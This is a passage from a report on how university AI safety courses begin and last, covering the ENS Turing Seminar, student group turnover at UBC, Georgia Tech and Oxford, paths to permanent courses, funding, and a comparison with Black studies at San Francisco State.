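The seminar began as a version of a reading-group curriculum, and its textbook, the Atlas, has so far spread mainly through courses without academic credit. Groups in Hungary, India, Norway and London have used it for eight-week programmes, often followed by four weeks of projects, and a group at the University of British Columbia has used it for a reading group. The largest cohort on the Atlas's list of courses had 236 participants in more than 30 countries. The two ENS editions are the only courses on that list described as part of a degree.

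The number of people who use the book is uncertain. Segerie's CV gives more than 1,000 students worldwide, while in a Manifund comment posted as charbel raphael, he gave a figure of thousands of students a year. The lower figure is safer, since the 236 participants in the largest cohort already make up nearly a quarter of it. Neither figure shows how many people finished the book.

### Whether it was the first

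CeSIA's announcement calls its courses "the only and first accredited AI Safety courses in France". It also suggests, with question marks, that they were the first in the European Union and in continental Europe. Segerie's 2026 CV claims, without a question mark, the first accredited course in the EU on the safety of general-purpose AI. A speaker biography from AI-Phi repeats this claim, but speakers usually supply their own biographies, so it adds little independent support.

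CeSIA's claim to be the only provider in France depends on what counts as AI safety. In 2023–24, Université Paris-Dauphine listed *Topics in trustworthy machine learning*, a 24-hour course worth four credits, under Olivier Cappé. The MVA itself offers Responsible Machine Learning, a ten-hour course on subjects such as fairness, accountability and transparency. If these courses count as AI safety, CeSIA's claim is wrong. However, neither appears to be about the risks of general-purpose AI, and on that narrower definition the Turing Seminar was probably the first course in the country.

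The European claim remains unproven. The official MVA list confirms that the seminar exists and carries credit, but it doesn't cover what other universities were teaching in 2022. To check the claim, someone would need to search the catalogues of several hundred universities in more than 20 languages. The seminar is certainly not the only such course now. The course that Abdelnabi and colleagues taught at Tübingen in 2026 carries six credits, more than twice as many as the seminar.

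### What other groups could copy

The seminar succeeded partly because of the MVA. The programme offers dozens of electives, including a hospital placement with a doctor and a short course on computer vision for cultural heritage, so an unusual 2.5-credit option doesn't look out of place. The MVA also attracts a large share of the country's AI students, the majority according to CeSIA, so an agreement with a single department was enough to reach people whom an American group would have to look for at ten universities. A group at Berkeley, by contrast, has to seek approval again every semester.

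The choice of teacher is easier to copy. Many student groups have a former member who graduated a year or two ago, works in the field and still knows people in the department. They could offer to teach a short elective, ideally after contributing a guest lecture or a project assignment to an existing course. An American department would normally have to appoint them as a lecturer or adjunct, and someone would have to pay them. EffiSciences and CeSIA could rely on volunteers and grants, but it isn't public whether ENS also pays for the teaching.

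Other groups can also use the teaching materials without asking anyone. The textbook and facilitation guides are free, the lectures are on YouTube in French, and CeSIA offers to help new courses design a curriculum. It also provides certificates, typically for people who attend at least 80 percent of the sessions, read the textbook and complete a project. A certificate isn't academic credit, but a department would ask for similar work, so a group that already has these requirements would have less to change when it applied for credit.

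## Keeping the teaching going when organisers graduate

Student-run programmes are hard to keep going mainly because their organisers graduate. If an undergraduate rather than Segerie had started the Turing Seminar in 2022, they would almost certainly have graduated by now.

A founding team spread evenly across four undergraduate years loses a quarter of its original members to graduation each summer and has none left after the fourth. Real teams probably shrink faster, because people tend to become organisers after completing a fellowship, so few are first-years. Master's students leave even sooner. The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative accepted 18 master's students and 18 undergraduates to its technical fellowship in autumn 2025.

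*Student groups should prioritize succession planning*, an older post about effective altruism groups, lists other weaknesses. Organisers have about four years to learn the job, most groups go dormant over the summer, and few students have managed people. The summer break is especially awkward for alignment teaching because a reading list from May may need revising by September, when the group also has to recruit and train facilitators.

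How long founders have to find a successor depends largely on when they start. Yejun Yun, who graduates in 2028, co-founded Yale's alignment group in 2024–25, according to Yale Daily News' *AI student groups grow amid debates spanning clubs and classrooms*. Yun could therefore stay for three more years. At the University of Virginia, Chin discovered AI safety the summer before his final year and then founded a group, which left him less than a year to find a successor.

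Some organisers leave before they graduate. In 2026 Kairos estimated that the most promising people in its programmes now begin making a difference in the field within five to nine months, down from an earlier estimate of one to three years. Kairos attributes the change mainly to a stronger sense of urgency, with more people dropping out of university to work on AI safety. Parv, one of the organisers behind Georgia Tech's 2025 review, is now chief of staff at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Student groups that exist to start careers will welcome such moves, but they lose a teacher each time.

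Good researchers may also not want to organise. A student who ran Oxford's AI safety group for a year was already busy and took the job largely because nobody else seemed willing. By the student's account, the group had set out to attract technically strong students interested in research, and had succeeded, but most of them weren't very organised and thought research was cooler and more prestigious than running a group.

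The year that followed was stressful. The organiser kept the previous year's plan without examining it much, tried to do too many things, and ended up with most of the dull work, such as putting up posters and setting up rooms. The organiser did enjoy hosting reading groups and research sprints, so perhaps some people in the group would have taught happily if someone else had handled the logistics. The next handover went well, but the organiser considers that lucky and thinks the group should have started planning for succession a year earlier. This is one person's account, and the organiser warns that the others might disagree.

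### The University of British Columbia

*Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, by Lucy and Josh, is the fullest account of students starting a group in their final year. In May 2024 the two undergraduates at the University of British Columbia (UBC), in Vancouver, attended a three-day workshop in California, where they met students who ran groups elsewhere. They decided to start their own that autumn, with one year left before they graduated.

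They hoped to get one to three students excited about AI safety. Over the summer they joined a mentoring programme for organisers, and had a team of four before their launch event. More than 50 people came, and three offered to help. In the first term, 58 people applied for the technical introductory programme, and the organisers admitted 32 and split them into four groups. Each group met for two hours a week in much the same format as Brown's fellowship, with a free dinner.

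A shortage of teachers limited what the group could offer even before anyone had graduated. In the second term 26 people applied, enough for two groups, but only one participant from the first term wanted to become a facilitator. The organisers also had nobody to lead an introductory programme on AI governance, so they ran a drop-in policy reading group instead. It averaged about five people, and its facilitators spent two to four hours a week preparing.

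A small survey may help explain why few participants go on to lead the discussion. At the first session, 22 participants rated how far they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI, and averaged 3.41 out of 5. At the seventh and last session, 16 participants averaged 3.69, with the same median of 3.5. Even that small rise could have come from less interested people dropping out. Students with a mild interest may attend all seven dinners, but most won't spend the next term leading the discussion.

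The organisers had little success with faculty either. They went to networking events with AI research groups, used personal connections and emailed a few professors who had worked on AI safety. They blame their limited time and the lack of professors with a clear interest in the subject. They also chose not to become an official university club, to avoid the bureaucracy, and then struggled all year to find rooms.

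In the second term Lucy left for a full-time fellowship in London, and the rest of the team took over her responsibilities, with one person leading each programme. This prepared the group for losing its founders, though they hadn't planned it that way. Lucy and Josh say the handover worked because most of the team were organised and needed little oversight. By the end of the year the team had 12 members. Finding successors was still hard, though the founders had known from the start they would need them. They advise others to sound out their most engaged members early and to have everyone write up their role before the school year ends.

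The group survived its first handover. UBC AI Safety's *F2025* (2025) announced a new technical reading group, meeting every two weeks from 24 September. UBC AI Safety lists 15 people at the first session, five at the third and ten at the sixth. Its *Fall Launch Social*, probably from the same autumn, lists 46. These counts may include people who registered and didn't come.

The policy reading group seems to have grown. UBC AI Safety's *Grok's Failures and Regulating AI-Generated Harm*, a session led by a master's student in early 2026, lists 14 people, nearly three times the first year's average, and its *Shaping & Diffusing AI Norms* lists 11. The successors also made some progress with academics. Dr Tworek of the Centre for the Study of Democratic Institutions was the guest for UBC AI Safety's *Electoral Misinformation in the Age of Generative AI*, and the policy group invited faculty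 as well as students.

It's less clear what happened to the introductory programme, which was the closest thing the group had to a course. The 2025–26 event listings are for socials and reading groups. The programme may have continued through an application form, as it had before, or the new organisers may have moved to formats such as reading groups, which can carry on with one committed host instead of the several needed for four weekly cohorts.

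### How many participants it takes to replace a teacher

Georgia Tech's figures show roughly how much recruiting a group has to do. The 16 introductory fellowship cohorts that Yixiong and Parv describe had 96 to 128 participants in all. Fewer than a fifth became engaged members, or at most about 19 to 26 people. More than 90 percent of the group's organisers and engaged members had come through the fellowship, so the group had few other sources of teachers.

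Only some engaged members will want to teach. If *R* is the number of teachers a group must replace, *e* the share of participants who become engaged and *t* the share of engaged members who agree to teach, the group needs *R* / (*e* × *t*) participants. Nobody has measured *t*, so the table uses three assumed values, with *e* at 20 percent. The last column instead uses UBC's result of one willing facilitator from 32 participants.

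| Teachers to replace | Half of engaged members teach | A quarter teach | A tenth teach | At UBC's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 participants | 20 | 50 | 32 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 100 | 64 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 200 | 128 |
| 8 | 80 | 160 | 400 | 256 |

Running sixteen cohorts a year takes about eight facilitators at a time, if the cohorts are split evenly between semesters and each person leads one. Two facilitators would leave in a typical year if the eight were spread evenly across four class years, and four would leave if half were in their final year. Georgia Tech recruited enough people to replace four facilitators if a quarter of engaged members were willing to teach, but not if only a tenth were. The real requirement is somewhat higher, because 20 percent is the organisers' upper estimate for *e*.

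A facilitator who leads a cohort of seven can expect at most 1.4 engaged members from it. If a quarter of those will teach, each cohort produces at most 0.35 of a new facilitator, so the facilitator has to lead about three cohorts to find one replacement. At one cohort a semester, this takes a year and a half, but a final-year student has only two semesters.

UBC's founders did find successors in that time, so the fellowship can't have been their only source. Two of the three people who volunteered at the launch event became core team members. UBC's rate is also based on one person's answer, and some participants who weren't ready to teach straight away might have agreed a year later.

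More demanding programmes don't seem to produce more teachers. Georgia Tech also ran study groups where people worked through a technical curriculum called ARENA and asked for help when they needed it. In 2025, soon after the study groups began, most of the eight people who had joined were planning to become AI safety researchers. By July 2026 about 40 people had taken part, but only two were still working with the group. The organisers blame this on a lack of regular contact. The group has since replaced the study groups with workshops of two or three hours.

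### Groups that ended

Most of the earliest American groups seem to have lasted, or at least to have successors. In 2022, one organiser listed student groups running substantial AI safety activities at 11 American universities. *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* (Chin and Rodskog, 2026) lists 36 leading universities and colleges without a group, and only one of the 11, New York University, is among them. New York University's effective altruism group may still teach some AI safety, which the 2026 list might not count.

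Virginia is another of the 11, but its teaching seems to have lapsed between 2022 and 2026. Effective altruism students there ran an alignment programme in spring 2022. By 2025–26 their group needed reviving, and Chin was founding a separate one for AI safety. A comparison of 2022 with 2026 wouldn't show other gaps like this. Organisers at Harvard, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, which are also among the 11, can draw on more money and more local researchers than most groups can, so the survival rate elsewhere is probably lower.

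The University of Southern California may be another case. AI Safety USC's *About Us* describes a group offering a curriculum, discussions and project work, yet the 2026 list includes USC among universities without a group. The page has no date, and Chin and Rodskog could have missed a small group, so this is weak evidence. Penn, where students are now reviving the old group, is a clearer example. Turnover is the obvious possible cause in all these cases, but the people who were running the groups at the time haven't published an explanation.

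A club can recover from low membership. The Yale Artificial Intelligence Association, a technical club that doesn't specialise in alignment, had few members until students revived it in spring 2025. By that autumn, its mailing list had about 400 people.

### Student-founded courses on other AI subjects

Courses on other AI subjects have faced the same problem. The Stanford Daily's *Classy classes* (2018) describes a course on AI and social good that three undergraduates designed and taught, with two more students helping to coordinate guest lecturers. One of the three was due to graduate in 2019 and the other two in 2020. They planned to teach it again the next spring, when all three would still be enrolled. Two student clubs had launched the course together, so the organisers could have recruited new teachers from them. It's unclear how long the course lasted after the founders graduated.

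Two better-known courses have lasted for different reasons. Students started Stanford's CS 25, a seminar on transformers, in 2021. Other students later took over much of the teaching, with a professor, Christopher Manning, as faculty adviser. At MIT, Alexander Amini and Ava Amini founded a short course on deep learning, 6.S191, while they were students. They kept teaching it after they finished their doctorates, so the course avoided turnover in much the same way as the Turing Seminar.

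Both courses had an advantage that an alignment course may lack. Transformers and deep learning are useful for almost any job in AI, and the recorded lectures have found large audiences online, which gives busy people a reason to keep teaching. An alignment course would need its own attraction, like MASLAB's robotics competition, and publishing student projects might provide one.

### Which remedies seem to work

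The evidence for the usual remedies is mostly organisers' own experience. No study has compared groups that used them with similar groups that didn't.

Choosing successors early is the best-supported approach. The main organiser of Yale's effective altruism group traditionally moves to an advisory role for their final year, and *Student groups should prioritize succession planning* credits this with increasing what the group could do. The most experienced person gives up the job a year early, but they are still on campus to answer questions about things nobody thought to write down.

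Georgia Tech's group does something similar. Gaurav Sett founded it in 2022 and has since left for a doctorate elsewhere. In April 2026, Georgia Tech described a board of ten and two co-directors, one in her second year and the other in his third, so they will probably graduate at different times. New organisers go through a two-week trial and then meet regularly one-to-one with an experienced organiser. The new organisers also take on much of the administration, which leaves the people who know most about AI safety more time for other work. That might have solved part of Oxford's problem. But the group also has outside funding and faculty advisers, so these practices may not be the only reason it has survived.

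Written handovers take little effort and are worth doing, but they can't do much by themselves. Yixiong and Parv recommend how-to guides for recurring jobs and a directory of contacts. *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* (2025) adds account passwords and a record of past failures. The password to the old email account would have helped Penn's new organisers, but the Oxford organiser inherited a working plan and followed it without much enthusiasm.

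Shared teaching materials help in a similar way. UBC's founders took their readings from the AI Safety Atlas and published their session plans for others to copy. Such materials save a new facilitator hours of preparation every week, but they did not give UBC more facilitators, who were harder to find than readings.

Doctoral students seem well placed to keep the teaching going because they often stay for five years, longer than most undergraduates. At UBC, a computer science doctoral student called Justice led a seven-week technical programme for 15 people. Few dropped out, which Justice attributes mostly to luck and free food. Running the programme took less time than the teaching assistant's job Justice would otherwise have done. But Justice would have preferred to be paid for AI safety research, and had applied unsuccessfully for a grant to do it. A doctoral student who gets such a grant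 may well stop teaching. There is also no published case of a doctoral student keeping a group going through several changes of undergraduate leaders.

Pay can make people more willing to take on the work. Yixiong and Parv think stipends are a worthwhile way to attract qualified facilitators, though they don't compare paid facilitators with unpaid ones. The Boston groups provide better evidence, but it supports hiring permanent staff more than paying stipends. In autumn 2022 the Harvard and MIT groups grew in three months from about 15 people reading papers together into two large organisations. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* says this required several organisers to work on it mostly full-time. Students can't keep that up alongside a degree, and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, which now supports both groups, was already hiring. Nearly four years later,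 the MIT group was still running its fellowship with experienced teaching assistants. Almost all the undergraduates of 2022 must have left by then, so having paid staff nearby probably helped.

Most universities have no such organisation nearby, so their groups depend on help from a distance. Kairos' Pathfinder Fellowship offers each group $500 to start with, a longer-term budget, regular calls with a mentor and a library of dozens of articles on running a group (*Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*, July 2025). Some graduate students can also get a stipend. Mentors have typically organised a group for at least a year, according to a call for applicants by Topaz. The fellowship was still recruiting organisers for this autumn (Pathfinder, 2026).

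A mentor is most useful to a new leader whose predecessor left little behind, as at Penn, but can't find a successor when nobody in a group wants the job. Two newer ideas come closer to solving that problem. Kairos plans to pay regional organisers to serve several groups each, and Chin and Rodskog are prepared to do some of the organising themselves, or send volunteers from other groups, during a promising group's first autumn. Both ideas are too new to have shown results.

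Outside funders can change too. Open Philanthropy passed the funding of most university AI safety groups to Kairos in 2025. Kairos had only three staff in January 2026, and its current funding covers two years. It reports how many organisers it supports, but it would be more useful to know how many of their groups are still teaching two years after the founders leave.

A continuing faculty sponsor may be the best protection for a class that carries credit. Professors backed MASLAB and CS 25 while the student teachers changed. Even a group that doesn't offer credit would benefit from having someone permanent to deal with the university. In November 2025 the University of Toronto listed one student as both director and primary contact of its AI safety group, whose official recognition was due to expire the following July. If that student had graduated without telling anyone about the deadline,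 the group could have lost its recognition over the summer.

A sponsor still has to find students every year who are able and willing to teach. At UBC's rate, a programme would need 32 people to replace even one teacher a year. A department that wants the subject taught regularly would find it easier to appoint someone.

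## From a first offering to a permanent course, faculty posts and programmes

Appointing an instructor for one term commits a department to very little. If the course has a special-topics number, the department can leave it off the next timetable without explaining why. After two or three offerings, it may have to either approve a permanent course or stop offering it. By then, a postdoc who taught the course may well have left. Professors stay longer, but they have to teach the courses that students need every year, so when a colleague goes on leave, the new seminar is the easiest thing to drop.

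Even instructors who like the subject take on other work. Stanford lists Lamparth, who created CS 120, as also teaching the course AI as Technology Accelerator in spring 2026.

A first offering can also depend on someone who isn't listed in the catalogue. A tenured professor is in charge of Harvard's CS 2881R, but one student wrote in Harvard's official evaluation that a single teaching fellow had devised the assignments. The head teaching fellow has said the course needed staff willing to put in a lot of time. Teaching fellows are often doctoral students, so the person who knows best how the projects work may leave long before the professor does. The staff reduced this risk by publishing the syllabus, assignments and most of the lectures.

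The second offering should be less work, which is worth telling a hesitant instructor. According to Stanford's schedules, nine of the 13 sessions in Lamparth's autumn 2024 CS 120 course returned a year later under the same or a slightly longer title. He replaced two lectures on interpretability with one and added a session on formal methods and safe interaction between people and AI.

### Steps to a permanent course

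The details vary by university, but a course that is going to last usually needs the following, in roughly this order.

1. A second offering, preferably within a year. Departments plan timetables months ahead, so the instructor should ask for the next date before the first offering ends. Niekum's course at UMass came back within the year, and Five Colleges notes that seats were saved for incoming graduate students.
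2. Figures from each offering. The useful ones are how many students applied, enrolled and finished, which degrees they were taking, and how they rated the course compared with the department's average.
3. A permanent number. The proposal generally needs a syllabus and a way of grading that another instructor could use, and has to explain how the course differs from existing ones.
4. A second person who can teach it, and who has preferably already given part of it.
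5. A place in degree requirements. It is much easier to become one of several courses that students can choose from than to become compulsory.

At Harvard, 30 students gave the course an average of 4.60 out of 5 for including work that pointed towards a possible dissertation topic or research lab. A department deciding whether to keep a graduate course may care more about this rating than about whether students enjoyed the course.

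It isn't always clear whether a course already has a permanent number. Harvard's evaluation gives the formal title of CS 2881R as "Topics in Foundations of ML: AI Alignment and Safety". That looks like a reusable title with this year's subject added, so the course may not yet have a number of its own. MIT's alignment course may have started with temporary numbers and later received a permanent one. MIT now calls it C42, but its web address contains the numbers S051 and S917, and MIT uses an S for special subjects.

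The second instructor probably matters most. Suppose each instructor has a 20 percent chance each year of leaving or no longer wanting to teach the course, and nobody recruits a replacement. With one instructor, the chance that the course still has a teacher after four years is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. With two instructors who decide independently, it is 1 − (1 − 0.8⁴)², or about 65 percent, and with three it is about 79 percent. The 20 percent is invented, and the results for two and three instructors are slightly too high because budget cuts could remove several people at once.

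Guest lectures are one way to find that person. Sydney Katz gave a guest lecture on validating AI systems in CS 120 in 2024 and 2025, and teaches a related Stanford course on safety-critical systems. Barak spoke in Henderson's class at Princeton in March 2025, six months before he began teaching his own course at Harvard. Many guests couldn't take over a course, though, because they work for AI companies. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic was on the schedule at Princeton, Harvard and Stanford in 2025, which also suggests instructors draw on a small pool of speakers.

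A small programme can make a new course compulsory soon after it is first taught. The instructor of a graduate course on ethics and activism in technology at the University of California, Santa Cruz, reports that the programme director made the course a degree requirement after one offering. The instructor had also worked there as a teaching assistant that year, so seniority apparently wasn't essential. Larger departments normally need a committee vote to do this. But a course can count towards a degree without being compulsory, as CS 2881R did for some of its students.

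### Which alignment courses have run again

An outdated website is poor evidence that a course has stopped. In late November 2026, the site for Stanford's CS 120 still showed the autumn 2025 schedule. That could mean the course didn't run in 2026, nobody updated the page, or the new material was elsewhere. In February, the Stanford Center for AI Safety still listed it as an autumn course.

An old page can also make a course look more current than it is. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Courses* still lists Introduction to AI Safety as a spring course called STS 10, although it was later offered in the autumn as CS 120. Departmental timetables are usually more reliable. Stanford University's preliminary *Course Schedule* (2025) lists CS 120 on Tuesday and Thursday afternoons that autumn, with Lamparth as instructor.

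The University of Utah's *CS 6960 Human-AI Alignment* is undated, but it must have run in autumn 2023, because its first class was on Monday 21 August and its last topics include a 2023 paper on catastrophic AI risks. It may therefore have been one of the three very new alignment courses that the instructor of the winter 2024 course knew about.

The table gives the known offerings of nine courses. "Unknown" means that there is no good evidence either way.

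| Course | Known offerings | Main instructor | Did it run in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard, CS 2881R | Autumn 2025, autumn 2026 | Barak | Yes |
| Stanford, CS 120 | Spring 2024, autumn 2024, autumn 2025 | Lamparth | Unknown |
| Princeton, COS 598A | Spring 2025 | Henderson | Unknown |
| Utah, CS 6960 | Autumn 2023 | Daniel Brown | Unknown |
| UMass Amherst, CS 690S | Spring 2026, autumn 2026 | Niekum | Yes, going by the listings |
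| MIT, AI Alignment | Spring 2026 | Flanigan and Zacka | Yes, going by the listing |
| UCSB, AI Alignment | Winter 2026 | Pogoncheff | Yes, going by the listing |
| Tübingen, AI Safety | Summer 2026 | Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Geiping | Yes, going by the listing |
| ENS, Turing Seminar | Every year since 2022, by its main teacher's account | Segerie | On the official list for 2026–27 |

Four of the nine courses have run, or been due to run, more than once. Three others have their first known offering in 2026, so they have had little chance to repeat. The other two, at Princeton and Utah, are the most likely to have lapsed, but the evidence is weak because a later offering may have left no public page.

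None of the nine courses is known to have changed its main instructor. Stanford's teaching on AI governance comes closest, but the later course was different and larger. So it is untested whether any of these alignment courses can continue without the person who designed it.

### The Texas course that grew from one credit to three

The University of Texas at Austin has published an unusually full account of how a course grew after its first offering. The course teaches AI literacy and spends one of its 14 weeks on alignment and existential threats. Faculty started it at a dean's request, so the account doesn't explain how students can start a course, but it shows what a department can do once one exists.

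*The Essentials of AI for Life and Society*, by Biswas, Fussell and colleagues, describes the first version of the course, a one-credit online seminar that ran in autumn 2023 and usually had a different lecturer each week. The team had six weeks to prepare it. Three computer science faculty led the team, which included a project manager and specialists in course design and assessment, and could draw on an existing university research programme on AI and society. The team considers this support critical to starting so quickly.

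The course attracted 788 people, but only 132 were undergraduates taking it for credit. Nearly all the rest were staff, graduate students and others at the university who audited it. Live attendance peaked at 387 in the first week and later fell to 170. Students rated the course 4.23 out of 5 and the instructors 4.33. The averages across the College of Natural Sciences were 4.00 and 4.20.

The team expected to offer a three-credit version later, so they collected evidence for it from the start. Every week they asked students what they would like to learn more about if the topic were expanded. More than 100 students replied each week, because completing the reflection counted towards their grade. Students also reported problems in their replies, such as readings that were too technical and lectures that needed more examples. Student groups could easily ask their own participants the same question.

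The larger version ran in autumn 2024. Xu, Procko and colleagues (2025), in *The Essentials of AI for Life and Society*, explain what changed.

| | One credit, autumn 2023 | Three credits, autumn 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Students taking it for credit | 132 | 213, of whom 206 finished |
| Teaching | A weekly live lecture, usually by a guest | Recorded lectures and a weekly live discussion with one instructor |
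| Readings | Chosen by each lecturer, often too hard | Easier texts that students discussed online |
| Assessment | Attendance, quizzes and short reflections | Quizzes, reflections, five assignments and an ethics report |
| Auditors | More than 650 | None |
| Degree requirements | None reported | Met a university ethics requirement |

Much of the new course came from the old one. The staff cut the recorded lectures into shorter videos and added questions between them. The assignments assumed no programming experience. In one, students trained an image classifier with a webcam and tested it on pictures from the internet, where it usually did worse. For the final report, students examined an AI tool of their choice and analysed one of its risks in depth, using at least six sources.

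There was good evidence of demand to support expanding the course, but weaker evidence of learning. Participants said they had learned a lot, but nobody tested them before and after. The two versions are also hard to compare because the second carried more credits and no longer included auditors. Much of the rise from 132 to 213 students may be due to the ethics requirement or to growing interest in AI. Still, the team had a stronger case than most people proposing new courses, since they could show the university a full course, above-average ratings and a list of problems they knew how to fix.

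An alignment course could grow in the same way. A one-credit seminar is much less work for a busy professor than a full course, and the recordings are a starting point for the next version. But the Texas team already had a dean who wanted the course. Without such a dean, a successful seminar could easily stay at one credit.

### One-off grants and salaried posts

Outside funders can pay for course design. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, invited applications for new courses on subjects related to its grantmaking. It recommended a $31,773 grant to the University of Utah for Daniel Brown to develop a course on human-AI alignment.

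The course ran, so the grant appears to have achieved its immediate purpose. Autumn 2023 is the only known offering, so it is less clear whether the course continued after the grant ended. Brown could reuse the lectures, three homework assignments and research project listed on the University of Utah page. The syllabus emphasises robots and how machines learn from people. If he also researches these topics, he has a good reason to teach the course again without extra pay.

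A grant of this size can secure little. As a rough example, if a lecturer teaches six courses a year and costs the university $120,000, including benefits, the Utah grant would pay for about three months of the post, or one and a half courses. Five years of the post would cost $600,000. A donor would have to give about $2.7 million to fund it permanently from an endowment that pays out 4.5 percent a year.

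Judging by these figures, funders who want courses to last could spend similar sums differently. About $20,000 would pay someone to cover one of a professor's usual courses, freeing the professor to teach alignment a second time. A funder could also make a grant conditional on the department agreeing in advance to offer the course twice. Both approaches would help the course get past its first offering, when it is most likely to disappear, but would not create a faculty post.

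A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, commenting on an account of Harvard's course, invited faculty and graduate students at other research universities to get in touch if they wanted to run a version of it. The grantmaker said the funder "may be able to help with administrative costs", but didn't give an amount or mention salaries. Such help would be most useful to a professor who already wants to teach the course and needs an assistant or a computing budget.

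With a salaried post, the university has to decide what its holder will teach after the first course ends. But someone hired for a fixed term may spend the last year looking for another job. If a funder pays for the post, the department should settle at the start whether it will take over the salary, since it will have much less bargaining power when the money is about to run out.

### Whether donors influence the teaching

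The Utah syllabus gives little support to the worry that outside donors will shape what students learn. Coefficient Giving has funded a great deal of work on catastrophic risks from AI, so critics might expect the courses it pays for to promote its view of the problem. But only one of the Utah course's 28 class meetings was about existential risk. Most of the others covered technical subjects such as learning from human preferences, and one was on ethics.

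Open Philanthropy chose which subjects were eligible for funding and then which applicants to support, so it could influence what universities taught without dictating a syllabus. A professor who wanted to develop a course on AI and labour rights, for example, might not have qualified. This is a reasonable concern, although most research funding works the same way, and a department remains free to pay for other courses itself.

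Companies have more direct interests. Corporate members of the Stanford Center for AI Safety can ask for any additional funding they give to go to a particular research area or a named faculty member. The centre says that its programme director decides where the money goes, and that it shares the results with the public as well as with all members. These are useful protections for research, but they don't directly cover teaching, and they can't stop a professor from thinking about what a sponsor would like to hear.

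Support can also come in kind. One student at Harvard thanked Barak for providing OpenAI credits. It isn't public who paid for them. Free access to one company's models makes students more likely to use those models, though the course encouraged students to try other companies' models too.

Harvard's students disagreed about the industry's influence on the course. One complained that it "takes current industry work on AI safety as gospel", while another found it useful to learn how companies think about the problem. One student came away less afraid of rapid progress in AI and another more determined to work on safety, so even if the course favoured the companies' views, it didn't affect everyone in the same way. However, these are a few anonymous comments, and students can't easily notice what a syllabus leaves out.

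The simplest remedy is to tell students who pays. Biswas and colleagues disclose that Peter Stone, who later helped expand the Texas course, is also paid as chief scientist of Sony AI, and that the university approved the arrangement. The public page for the Utah course doesn't mention the grant. A line about funding would be easy to add to every syllabus and would let students judge the reading list for themselves.

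### Faculty hires, centres and programmes

No faculty appointment is known to have come from a student alignment group. There may have been one, since job advertisements seldom explain why a department decided to hire. Most of these groups are also only a few years old, and a department can take several years to get a post approved, advertised and filled. For now, student organisers shouldn't tell anyone that their teaching is likely to lead to a professorship.

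Some university centres look like possible exceptions. Berkeley AI Risk, for example, lists more than 40 campus units, from statistics to music, where its members work or study. But it doesn't credit a student group with starting it, its two organisers already had academic posts, and it doesn't appear to have created any new ones.

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative has had a clearer effect on teaching. Lamparth held his postdoc there and at two other places at Stanford, according to Stanford's older biography of him. The initiative's list of courses taught by its professors and postdocs includes a three-unit course on AI and power, taught by Anna Ferl. Students may well have helped to set up the initiative, but the list doesn't mention them. The posts it offered were temporary, so it has been quicker to produce courses than lasting jobs.

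The Stanford Center for AI Safety is much larger, with more than 16 affiliated faculty from seven departments and eight postdoctoral and visiting scholars. Its research includes self-driving cars, aircraft and mathematical proofs that software behaves as intended. Those subjects had established researchers long before students began running alignment fellowships, so the fellowships probably contributed little to the centre. It could still help a student group because it has people who could teach the subject and an interest in filling its list of courses.

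The University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory is another centre that student organisers might hope to imitate, but no documented faculty hire there traces back to a student alignment group either. The research centre planned at Georgia Tech has the clearest link to students, since the student group itself reports the dean's approval. If the centre opens and hires someone to teach, it could become the first good example of such a hire. So far, the best-documented job to grow out of this kind of teaching is outside a university, at CeSIA, which the Turing Seminar's main teacher co-founded.

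### Black studies at San Francisco State

Student-run teaching has led to academic posts before. In the 1960s, students at San Francisco State College ran an Experimental College where they organised their own classes. The Black Student Union used it to teach Black history and culture. In 1968 the college hired the sociologist Nathan Hare to plan a Black studies programme.

The classes gave the students a subject and some experience of teaching it, but the students wanted a full department with its own faculty. They had to strike to get one, and the strike began that November and lasted more than four months. The settlement in March 1969 included a department of Black studies, which opened that autumn as part of a new school of ethnic studies. Hare had lost his post by then because the college's president refused to renew his contract.

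In *From Black Power to Black Studies* (2007), the sociologist Fabio Rojas found that the Black studies programmes that survived in the United States generally came to resemble other academic units. They hired scholars with conventional research careers and worked with existing departments. Programmes that put political activism or community education first had more difficulty lasting.

This finding probably applies to alignment too. A course that mainly recruits people to a cause is likely to struggle once its first supporters leave. Recognised scholarship and ordinary grading give a department less reason to close a course, but the subject may lose some of what attracted students. Many of the students who fought for Black studies wanted it to serve Black communities outside the university, and wouldn't have considered a conventional department a complete success.

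In other ways the two cases are very different. The students at San Francisco State had a mass movement behind them and could bring a campus to a halt, which no alignment group could do. They were also objecting to racial exclusion from the curriculum and the university itself. Student alignment groups are asking for more teaching on a subject that some faculty already research, and many of these groups rely on professors' goodwill and outside funding.

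Black studies also needed new departments because existing ones had largely neglected it. Alignment fits fairly well into computer science, with some of it in philosophy, law and political science, so a department of alignment seems unlikely and unnecessary. A more realistic aim is for an existing department to advertise a post that includes teaching alignment. Even then, the department would have to compete with AI companies for candidates, a problem San Francisco State didn't face in 1969.

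## Judging whether student teaching led to the official course

At several universities, a student group taught alignment before a professor did. That order alone doesn't show that the student teaching led to the professor's course, since the professor may have had other reasons for teaching it. No alignment course's origins are as clearly documented as those of the department that students won by striking at San Francisco State.

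Students can also influence a course by giving a professor the idea, getting the department to offer it sooner than it otherwise would have, suggesting readings, or enrolling in it. An organiser who says the group "helped" could mean any of these.

### What else leads professors to teach alignment

A professor's own research may be enough to explain an official course. University of Toronto's *Past Courses* shows that Roger Grosse taught graduate topics courses on uncertainty in machine learning models in 2017, on how neural networks train in 2021 and 2022, and on AI alignment in winter 2024. His university biography describes a similar shift in his research, from how networks train to alignment. Given that history, one would expect him to teach an alignment seminar at about that time, whatever students were doing. His seminar is almost certainly the winter 2024 course whose instructor knew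 of only four earlier ones at major universities, since the subject and term match.

At Princeton, Hazan's *Teaching* lists a seminar called AI Safety & Alignment in autumn 2023, among courses that are otherwise on machine learning theory and control. He doesn't say why he departed from those subjects. Henderson taught a seminar with the same title in spring 2025, under a different number. Princeton may therefore be the closest example of an alignment course passing from one professor to another, although the two could have planned their courses separately.

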